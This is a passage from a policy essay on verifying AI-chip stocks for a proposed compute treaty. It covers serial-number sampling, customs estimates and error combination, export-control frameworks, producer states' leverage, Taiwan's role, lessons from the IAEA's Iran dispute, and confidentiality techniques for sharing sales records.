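The most useful further record is the receiving state's chip register. The permits should name a destination, and the chipmakers should have the serial numbers. If the receiving state has registered at least 20,000 H100e of the supposedly re-exported chips, and inspectors can confirm the chips are there, the declaring state stays in the lower tier.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. Suppose all the re-exported chips are the same model and inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random from the permits. If only the 20,000 H100e needed had left, a third of the chips on the permits, inspectors would expect to find about 10 of the 30 at the destination. The chance of finding 20 or more would be about 1 in 5,000, so finding 20 would be strong evidence that enough chips had left.

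If the receiving state has no register, its customs entries would be a weaker substitute. At the prices above, 60,000 H100e would appear as $840 million to $1.2 billion of server imports. The entries could confirm that expensive servers arrived, but not that they were the same servers. Certificates showing that the state had destroyed at least 20,000 H100e would also establish the tier, provided inspectors had watched the destruction.

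Failing to find the chips at the destination would prove much less than finding them. The chips might never have left the declaring state, or a smuggler might have sent them to a third country after they crossed the border. The permit would be misleading in either case, but only chips that never left would count towards the declaring state's stock.

The treaty body would then have to look inside the declaring state. An undeclared site with 60,000 H100e would draw roughly 50 to 85 megawatts, depending on the chip model, and might show up in electricity records. Sixty sites with 1,000 H100e each would be much harder to find, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether a search could find clusters of that size.

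Inspectors could also start from the sales records. The declared stock and permitted re-exports account for 460,000 of the 520,000 H100e delivered, leaving about 11.5% unexplained. If inspectors checked 40 randomly chosen chips from the sales records, they would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one unexplained chip. But if they found five, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 27%, or 22,000 to 139,000 H100e. Spot checks could therefore reveal a problem, but the treaty body would need the full list of serial numbers to determine how many chips are unexplained.

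### How the errors combine

The lowest customs estimate assumes both a low AI share and a high price, and the highest assumes the reverse. If errors in the share and the price are unrelated, they will rarely both be extreme. If every value in each range is also equally likely, the 90% range is about 366,000 to 604,000 H100e, and there is roughly a 35% chance that the stock is above the boundary.

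The errors may well be related, though, because the newest AI servers tend to give the most computing per dollar, and a state that buys mostly those will also have a high AI share. If the share always rises as the price per H100e falls, the 90% range widens to about 338,000 to 654,000, and the chance of exceeding the boundary rises to 42%. If the share and the price instead rose together, their effects would almost cancel, and the estimate would stay between 464,000 and 475,000. A treaty body that doesn't know how the two are related shouldn't report the narrow range.

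Adding a rough estimate to a good one gains little precision. If the figure from deliveries and permits has a standard error of 20,000 H100e, the customs figure has one of 70,000, and the errors are independent, the best weighted average has an error of:

1 ÷ √(1/20,000² + 1/70,000²) ≈ 19,200

So the customs data reduce the error by only 800 H100e. They are more useful for detecting large omissions. If net imports had been $20 billion, the lowest customs estimate would have been 650,000, far above the 520,000 that chipmakers recorded. The treaty body would then have had good reason to look for a supplier missing from the chipmaker records.

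The assumption that the records are independent may not hold, because the same false document can enter more than one of them. Suppose an exporter obtained permits for 60,000 H100e, filed customs entries for them and kept the chips. The permits and customs figures would agree only because both relied on what the exporter reported. Net imports would also be too low, and correcting them would raise both ends of the customs range by 60,000, to 385,000 and 739,000. The receiving state's register is a better check because the exporter doesn't write it.

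Errors can also be shared between periods. For its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI divided 2025 into three parts because the H20 restrictions changed the market partway through. It applied one shared random adjustment to all three, because with separate adjustments a high draw in one part would often have offset a low draw in another, making the year's total look too certain.

A treaty body that adds up quarterly figures would face the same problem. If each of four equal quarters has an error of 20% and the errors are unrelated, the annual total has an error of 10%. If all four errors come from the same wrong price, the annual error is still 20%.

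### False alarms and missed cases

Most states with a gap in their records may be honest, because most states are honest. Suppose a treaty has 100 members and five have under-declared by enough to matter. One test of the records flags 80% of the dishonest declarations and 10% of the honest ones. A second test has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's.

| Rule for opening a case | Dishonest states flagged, out of 5 | Honest states flagged, out of 95 |
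|---|---|---|
| One test finds a gap | 4 | 9.5 |
| Both tests find a gap | 3.2 | about 1 |
| Either test finds a gap | 4.8 | about 18 |

With one test, only about 30% of the flagged states are dishonest. Requiring both tests to find a gap raises this to 77%, but nearly two of the five dishonest states then go unflagged. Opening a case when either test finds a gap catches almost all the dishonest states, but also means questioning 18 honest ones. That is probably acceptable if the first step is only a letter, but not if it is a sanction.

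These figures become much worse if the tests share errors. If half the honest states that fail one test also fail the other, perhaps because both tests use the same badly kept customs entries, only 40% of the states that fail both are dishonest. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another, but this works only if the methods fail in different cases.

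A state trying to hide chips would look for the weakest check. As Baker and colleagues note, it might also divide a violation into pieces too small for any one check to detect. In the example, a state with an apparent stock of 460,000 H100e could exceed the boundary by smuggling in 15,000, falsely reporting 15,000 as scrapped and falsely reporting another 15,000 as re-exported. Each piece is about 3% of the apparent stock, and inspectors could easily dismiss it as an error.

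To catch such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that matters. If a treaty aimed to detect 100,000 hidden H100e, a gap of 50,000 in any one record would be enough to start an inquiry, so the hypothetical state's gap of 60,000 would be too.

Smuggled chips might produce no gap because they could be missing from both the state's customs data and the sellers' records of deliveries there, so 520,000 isn't a firm upper limit. If the state had 460,000 H100e from recorded deliveries and more than 40,000 from smugglers, it would belong in the higher tier. Chips bought before the records began could also put it in that tier, since an opening stock of 50,000 instead of zero would raise the expected total to 510,000.

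### Chips that have arrived but aren't yet in use

If owners register chips only once they are running, the delay after delivery creates a gap of its own:

gap from delay = monthly deliveries × average delay in months

If the hypothetical state received 25,000 H100e a month and took about two and a half months to install them, roughly 60,000 H100e would always be missing from its register. The gap would grow with its imports, even if every declaration was honest.

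An analyst can use serial numbers to tell a delay from a hidden stock. If the state is honest, the chips missing from the March register should appear in the June register, and any chips missing in June should be from newer deliveries. If the same chips are still missing in June, slow installation is a poor explanation. An analyst who saw only the totals might find a gap of 60,000 in both months and be unable to tell a delay from a hidden stock.

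The treaty could avoid much of this by counting chips from delivery. The draft by Scher and colleagues appears to count chips in a warehouse, because it covers any large enough set of AI chips in one place, connected or not. States would still need a few weeks to update their registers, and the treaty body would have to compare deliveries and declarations as of the same date.

### When to ask, inspect or reclassify

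Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate one company or site more closely, or use more intrusive methods than usual. In extreme cases it could demand that the state switch off some clusters during the investigation. It could also impose part of a penalty, so a state couldn't gain by creating one ambiguous case after another.

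For a gap in the records, three of these decisions would matter most:

| Response | Reasonable trigger | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The gap is larger than ordinary errors and delays | 60,000 H100e are missing from the declaration |
| Inspection | The answer fails, and the chips in doubt could change the tier | The state can't show that 20,000 H100e left or were scrapped |
| Reclassification | Strong evidence puts the stock above the boundary | Inspectors find more than 100,000 undeclared H100e |

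Asking a state a question takes little effort, so the treaty body can do it on fairly weak evidence. It should ask about specific chips without revealing everything the sellers have reported, and Iraq's revised figures illustrate why. Harack and colleagues raise the option of automating checks on computations and having people review only the ambiguous results. The same arrangement would suit serial numbers. Software could match the registers every month, and staff could write to states about any entries that remained unmatched.

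An inspection needs better evidence because it is intrusive and the number of inspections is limited. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per state each year, so if the missing chips were spread over sixty sites and each inspection covered one, inspectors could visit only a third of the sites in a year.

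The draft also requires every member of its governing council to approve an inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each country would still do its own verification using all the data the treaty body collects, but this wouldn't give it the right to enter the other's buildings.

The evidence needed for reclassification depends on the cost of each mistake. If *W* is the cost of wrongly moving a state up and *M* is the cost of wrongly leaving it in the lower tier, the treaty body should reclassify when the probability that the state is above the boundary exceeds:

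*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If wrongly moving a state up a tier is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it where it is, the threshold for moving it is 80%, compared with anything above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. The customs estimate gives a probability of 35% to 42%, which would justify questioning the state but not moving it. Harack and colleagues leave states to decide how certain they need to be and what they are willing to give up for more certainty. Negotiators would do well to settle both questions before anyone knows which state the first dispute will concern.

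If the treaty copied the nuclear rule for material in transit, and no state had confirmed receiving the re-exports, the treaty body would attribute 460,000 H100e to the hypothetical state, even if its declaration of 400,000 was otherwise right. If the treaty also counted the missing 60,000 until the state proved they had been destroyed, the total would be 520,000, and the state would move up immediately.

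To avoid punishing a state whose chips smugglers had taken, the treaty might at first impose only the higher tier's reporting and inspection duties, and delay that tier's limits on AI training until inspectors had finished. A state that refused the inspection could face the full obligations sooner. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so the treaty body wouldn't have to prove where the chips were before responding.

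## The leverage of states that make the chips

The test of the hypothetical state depended on chipmakers' delivery records, which a state without a chip industry couldn't have produced. Most of those records are in the United States and Taiwan, while China has the records of its own factories. States that have these records can influence what a treaty body concludes about other states. A state that controls exports can also decide how many chips others acquire.

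### Four separate powers

| Power | Example | How a state could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the records | Nvidia's sales ledger, TSMC's wafer records, American licence files | Keep evidence about its own chips out of reach |
| Choosing which records to release | Sending the treaty body one country's file and not another's | Expose a rival and protect an ally |
| Defining the unit | TPP, which American officials wrote for export controls | Pick a measure that makes its own stock look small |
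| Licensing exports | American limits on how many chips a country may buy | Keep another state below a tier boundary |

The same party doesn't always have all four. Nvidia keeps its own ledger, but the American government grants the licences. Taiwan's factories make most of the chips, but US export law lets Washington decide where many of them may go. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept that law's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

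Selective release may be the hardest of these abuses to notice. Suppose the United States has sales files showing that an ally and another state have each hidden 40,000 H100e. If it withholds the ally's file, everything the treaty body receives is true, but the ally's hidden chips go unnoticed.

The unit used to measure compute can matter as much as the number of chips. A state with 200,000 H20s has about 30,000 H100 equivalents measured by TPP, but about 240,000 measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. If the tier boundary is 100,000, the state is in the lower tier by TPP and the higher tier by bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, so it would have a reason to prefer TPP if the higher tier brought restrictions. Its preference might change as it replaced them with Huawei chips that use slower memory.

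### The AI Diffusion framework

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion framework, which sorted the world's countries by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the terms:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | Few limits on companies based there |
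| Second tier | Most other countries | Licences normally granted up to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then refused |
| Third tier | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Licences normally refused |

The second-tier allocation was worth about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that the US cap on AI chip exports applied to countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. A country could get up to twice as many chips if its government gave assurances to the US government.

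According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a second-tier company such as G42, from the United Arab Emirates, could get its own limit by applying for a special status and making commitments on security and human rights. Its imports would then no longer count towards its country's allocation. According to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), such a company could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 H100s by 2027. Trusted American companies could have put up to 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country.

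BIS planned to publish a running total for each country on a dashboard, described in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It called the allocation a limit on the installed base, meaning the chips a country has, but it counted the chips it had licensed. The two could differ a lot:

| Chips | In BIS's count | In the country |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed but never shipped | Yes | No |
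| Exported before 2025 | No | Yes |
| Bought by a company with its own limit | No | Yes |
| Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year | Apparently not, since they needed no licence | Yes |
| H20s and weaker chips | No | Yes |

A treaty body that used the dashboard as a measure of national stocks would therefore have overcounted some countries and badly undercounted others.

#### Objections and repeal

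The framework restricted more than 120 countries, including some members of the European Union, according to De La Feld (2025). Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Baltic states, all NATO allies of the United States, were in the second tier. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market.

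Nvidia objected to the whole system, calling it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but its complaint about secrecy would apply equally to a treaty whose tiers one supplier had designed.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that one version of the announcement described the repeal as "announced" and another as "initiated". GAO found that the framework was still legally in effect a year later, although officials were acting as if it were gone. The government didn't formally repeal most of it until the November 2026 rule.

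For 18 months, American regulations set a limit for Switzerland that nobody enforced. No other government had a vote on the original tiers, the decision not to enforce them, or the repeal.

The November rule singled out a different group, the five countries that now need licences because of diversion risk. Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*), but it was discussing the details with American officials only after the rule came out. A treaty would need to let a state make its case before moving it into another tier.

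### How a licence could decide a treaty tier

A compute treaty would place states in tiers according to their computing capacity. The Diffusion framework grouped states first and then limited their capacity according to their group. A chip-supplying state with a similar policy could therefore decide which treaty tier another state reached.

Suppose a treaty had given a seat on its governing council to states with more than 100,000 H100e. A second-tier state that began 2025 with 40,000 H100e could have bought about 50,000 more under its allocation, for a total of 90,000. If it had given Washington the assurances that doubled its allocation, it could have reached 140,000 and gained a seat.

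If the treaty counted chips by location, an American company could also have pushed a small host country over the boundary into the higher tier, whatever the country's own companies owned. Google has about 5 million H100e, so one large project using 7% of them would have put 350,000 in the host country.

After dropping the framework, the Trump administration negotiated with Gulf states separately. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment report that the first phase of a Saudi deal let the state-backed company Humain buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. If these were GB200s, which the pair rate at about 2.5 H100s each, the purchase would equal 45,000 H100s, nearly all of the old national allocation. The administration was also reportedly considering a deal that would let G42 buy the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027.

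A supplier keeps some influence after delivery. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to stop granting export licences the American government's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. If chips last four years, a state that has bought them at a steady rate has to replace a quarter of its stock each year. After two years without licences, only about half of its chips would still work.

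They suggest that Washington could use this leverage to ask for concessions unrelated to AI, including support for American positions at the UN. They don't claim that the Gulf deals contained such terms. A state that feared losing its chip supply might also hesitate to vote for an inspection of an American data centre.

### Why a treaty would use producers' records anyway

The treaty body would be worse off without the producers because it would have to rely mainly on the declaring state's own customs entries and registers. TSMC and a few chip designers could supply most of the production data, and a state such as Malaysia can't edit their files. The companies also created those files to collect payment, usually long before anyone knew which country would be in dispute.

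Nvidia and the American government are more useful as a pair because their interests sometimes differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips and officials want to catch diversion, so they are fairly unlikely to invent the same accusation against a good customer. But they aren't fully independent, because Nvidia needs licences from the government and so has a reason not to contradict it.

A producer may also have a reason to falsify its export records. If the United States recorded 100,000 H100e as shipped to Malaysia but secretly kept them, its apparent stock would fall by less than 1%, while Malaysia's would rise enough to cross the boundary in the earlier example. Malaysia's best defence would be its import records. The treaty body should therefore suspect exporters of overstating shipments as readily as it suspects importers of hiding them.

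A chipmaker's commercial interest usually favours its customers instead, which is why Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed was hard to trust.

The worst problem is probably the evidence about the chip-producing states themselves. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing, or 14.4 million H100e out of 20 million. If it left 5% of that out of its declaration, it would be hiding 720,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Those smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's total. Yet an American chip delivered to an American data centre needs no export licence, and American companies hold most of the records that would reveal the omission.

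China has the same advantage with the chips it makes at home, and it could gain the other powers of a supplier if Huawei exported more of them. Huawei is expected to make about 880,000 H100e in 2026. If a ninth of that went to one country, almost 100,000 H100e would not appear in Nvidia's, TSMC's or BIS's records, and the treaty body would have to ask Beijing about them.

Outside estimates of the number of smuggled chips are uncertain enough that the United States and China could argue over them. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, so an American official and a Chinese official could cite the same research for very different figures.

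### Taiwan

A treaty body can check American sales figures against TSMC's production data, and other countries' import records against Taiwan's export records. But Taiwan has been outside the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, so a treaty body within the UN system couldn't simply admit Taiwan as a member.

Other organisations have found ways to work with Taiwan. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China joined. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific lets Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity", although China is also a member. Nuclear inspectors work in Taiwan under the arrangement with the United States mentioned earlier.

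The nuclear arrangement would be a poor model for chips if it gave Washington control over the data. China could then reject TSMC's figures as American evidence, with some justification. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, the Diffusion framework placed it in the first tier, and TSMC already screens its customers to comply with American rules. When TSMC's records support an accusation by Washington, the treaty body should not automatically treat them as independent confirmation.

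A customs-territory arrangement looks more promising. Taiwan's customs service could send its export entries directly to the treaty body, which would list Taiwan separately without taking a position on whether it is a state. China has accepted this kind of arrangement for trade and fisheries, though chips are much more sensitive. The body could also sign a contract with TSMC for production data. That would avoid the question of statehood altogether, but a company can end a contract more easily than a government can leave a treaty.

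The treaty would also have to specify how to count chips located in Taiwan. Adding them to China's total would imply that Beijing controls them, and leaving them out would create a place to hide chips. Listing them separately would avoid both problems.

If Taiwan stopped sending records, perhaps because of a blockade or American pressure, the treaty body would lose its best check on the United States as well as on importers. It should therefore keep its own copies of past records.

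### The IAEA's dispute with Iran

The IAEA has spent years defending its use of documents from member states. In 2005 it learned that one state had obtained a collection of documents about Iran's nuclear programme. IAEA (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, engineering drawings and other material on a uranium-processing project, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose section to carry a new payload.

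The agency showed Iran some of this material between February and May 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged. Most of the assessment dealt with defects in the documents' form and format.

Iran had a reasonable complaint about access. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), the agency's head told its Board that much of the material had arrived only in electronic form and that the agency didn't have permission to give Iran copies. He said releasing the less sensitive documents would help the investigation. In another statement, ElBaradei asked the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. According to Space Daily, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, asked reporters, "How come we can question a country without giving authentic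 documents?"

The supplying states also influenced the timing of the case. In May 2008 the agency couldn't show Iran that the uranium project was connected to the missile work. The agency was later shown documents that established a link, but Iran had already sent its 117-page reply, which therefore couldn't have answered arguably the most important part of the accusation.

The IAEA tried to test the information it had received. It questioned the supplying state about its forensic work and underlying sources, collected information from more than ten other states, studied satellite images and interviewed people who had been involved. In 2011 it judged the information credible overall because the technical details, names and dates were consistent, and it repeated that judgement in its final assessment (IAEA 2015). But consistency is weaker evidence if several states got their information from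 the same source, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

The argument continued in 2025, when, according to Rudaw, Iran accused the agency of relying on "extensively forged documents" from Israel, which hasn't signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A treaty body could settle a dispute over chip records more easily than one over the Iranian documents. Inspectors can check a sales file with serial numbers by looking for the machines, or by finding them in another state's register. The Iranian documents were largely about studies and plans, which may leave nothing to count. Still, an accused state would probably call an American sales file a forgery too.

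### Requiring two independent sources

A treaty could require two independent sources before anyone makes a formal accusation. Whether two records are independent depends on the fact in dispute. Nvidia's ledger and TSMC's production data are fairly good independent evidence of how many chips exist. Nvidia's invoice and an American licence are much weaker evidence of where the chips went, because a buyer's lie about the destination could appear in both. Taiwan's export entry and Malaysia's import entry would be better evidence if different companies filed them.

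This requirement, though, would protect the largest producers most if applied strictly. If SMIC makes a chip for Huawei and the chip stays in China, there may be no second source outside the Chinese government's control. The United States would have similar protection for many of its domestic deliveries, but a Malaysian importer would leave records in several countries.

The treaty could allow an inspection based on one credible source and require a second source only for a finding of non-compliance. The inspection could provide that second source. A false tip would subject an innocent producer to an inspection, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is being unable to check producers at all.

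### Disclosure and a right of reply

Iraq adjusted its story when it learned what inspectors knew, while Iran could complain that it had to answer documents it wasn't allowed to keep. The treaty body can avoid both problems by disclosing its evidence after a state has made its declaration but before reaching any finding.

Some suppliers of evidence will refuse to show it to the accused state, perhaps to protect a spy or a whistleblower. The treaty body could use that evidence to decide where to inspect, but not as proof of a violation. Some guilty states would escape as a result, but that is probably better than letting a rival convict a state with evidence the state can't examine.

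Sales records are easier to disclose than intelligence. The accused state needs the chip model, serial numbers, delivery date and address. The seller could black out prices and other customers' names.

The IAEA already circulates states' replies to its reports. It published a critical report on Iran on 31 May 2025, received Iran's response on 3 June and sent the response to all member states, according to the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A compute treaty could do the same but give states more time to reply, since a state might have to trace thousands of chips.

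The accused state's reply should account for the chips as well as the paperwork. For each missing serial number, the state could show inspectors the chip, prove that it had left the country or been destroyed, or deny receiving it. If the state denied receipt, the seller should have to produce a signed receipt or an import entry. Otherwise a supplier could report chips that the state never received and had no way to account for.

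### Equal checks on producers

Chip-producing states should have to submit the same records about themselves as about their customers. In the United States, Nvidia, Google's suppliers and others would report their domestic deliveries, and TSMC's figures could help check those reports. China would have to open the production records of SMIC, Huawei and Chinese memory makers, and monitors would have to verify them at the factories.

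Equal checks don't mean equal numbers of inspections. Suppose the treaty body wants a 95% chance of noticing that 100,000 chips are missing from a state's stock. It picks serial numbers at random from complete production records and looks for the chips. For simplicity, every chip is an H100:

| State's recorded stock | Share missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 million | 5% | 59 |
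| 14.4 million | 0.7% | 430 |

The United States would need about 30 times as many checks as the smallest state in the table. If inspectors checked 14 chips in each state, they would have only about a 9% chance of noticing the same omission in the United States.

Even 430 checks are feasible, but getting a complete list of chips to sample from is harder. A producer that kept a batch of chips off its factory records would also keep them out of the sample, so permanent monitoring at factories matters most for producers.

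### Who keeps the records

Sending the monthly records to a neutral secretariat would greatly reduce the leverage a government gains from releasing them selectively. If the government later stopped cooperating, the secretariat would still have the earlier records. But the suppliers would have to trust the secretariat's staff with their customers' secrets, and a single leak could end the arrangement.

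Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could expose sensitive information and centralise power. They recommend technologies that protect confidentiality, and some fairly simple ones would suit sales records. For instance, the treaty body could learn the total number of chips sold to a state without seeing each seller's figure.

Suppose three companies have sold the state 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 H100e. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

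| Company | True sales | Random numbers | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | +17,000 and +42,000 | 109,000 |
| B | 30,000 | −17,000 and +8,000 | 21,000 |
| C | 20,000 | −42,000 and −8,000 | −30,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The random numbers cancel, so the total is right, although none of the three figures sent reveals a company's sales. (Real systems would use much larger random numbers.)

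Reporting only a combined total for all companies protects honest companies but also hides a dishonest one. If company A reports 20,000 chips instead of 50,000, the total is wrong and nobody can see why. A total also contains no serial numbers, so inspectors couldn't use it to find a missing chip. Totals would work for routine comparisons, as long as the treaty body could open the underlying files when a total didn't match a declaration.

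To make sure the files still existed and nobody had changed them, each supplier could deposit a digital fingerprint of its records every month. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one serial number would change it. If a supplier produced a file two years later, the secretariat could recompute the code and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the file for the dispute, but not that the original was accurate.

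The full files could be deposited in encrypted form, with the key split among five parties so that any three could open them. If the United States and China each held one part, neither could read a rival's files alone, but the other three parties could open a file even if both governments objected. Both might reject the plan for that reason. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each of them a veto over inspections, and they would probably want one here too.

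None of these arrangements would limit a supplier's power to refuse licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a verification tool can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve its use. By that logic, a supplier would need the treaty body's agreement before cutting off a state for breaking the treaty. Washington would be unlikely to accept this, since it also refuses licences for its own reasons. Negotiators could more easily limit the effect of a refusal by not tying council seats or votes to how many chips a state has bought.
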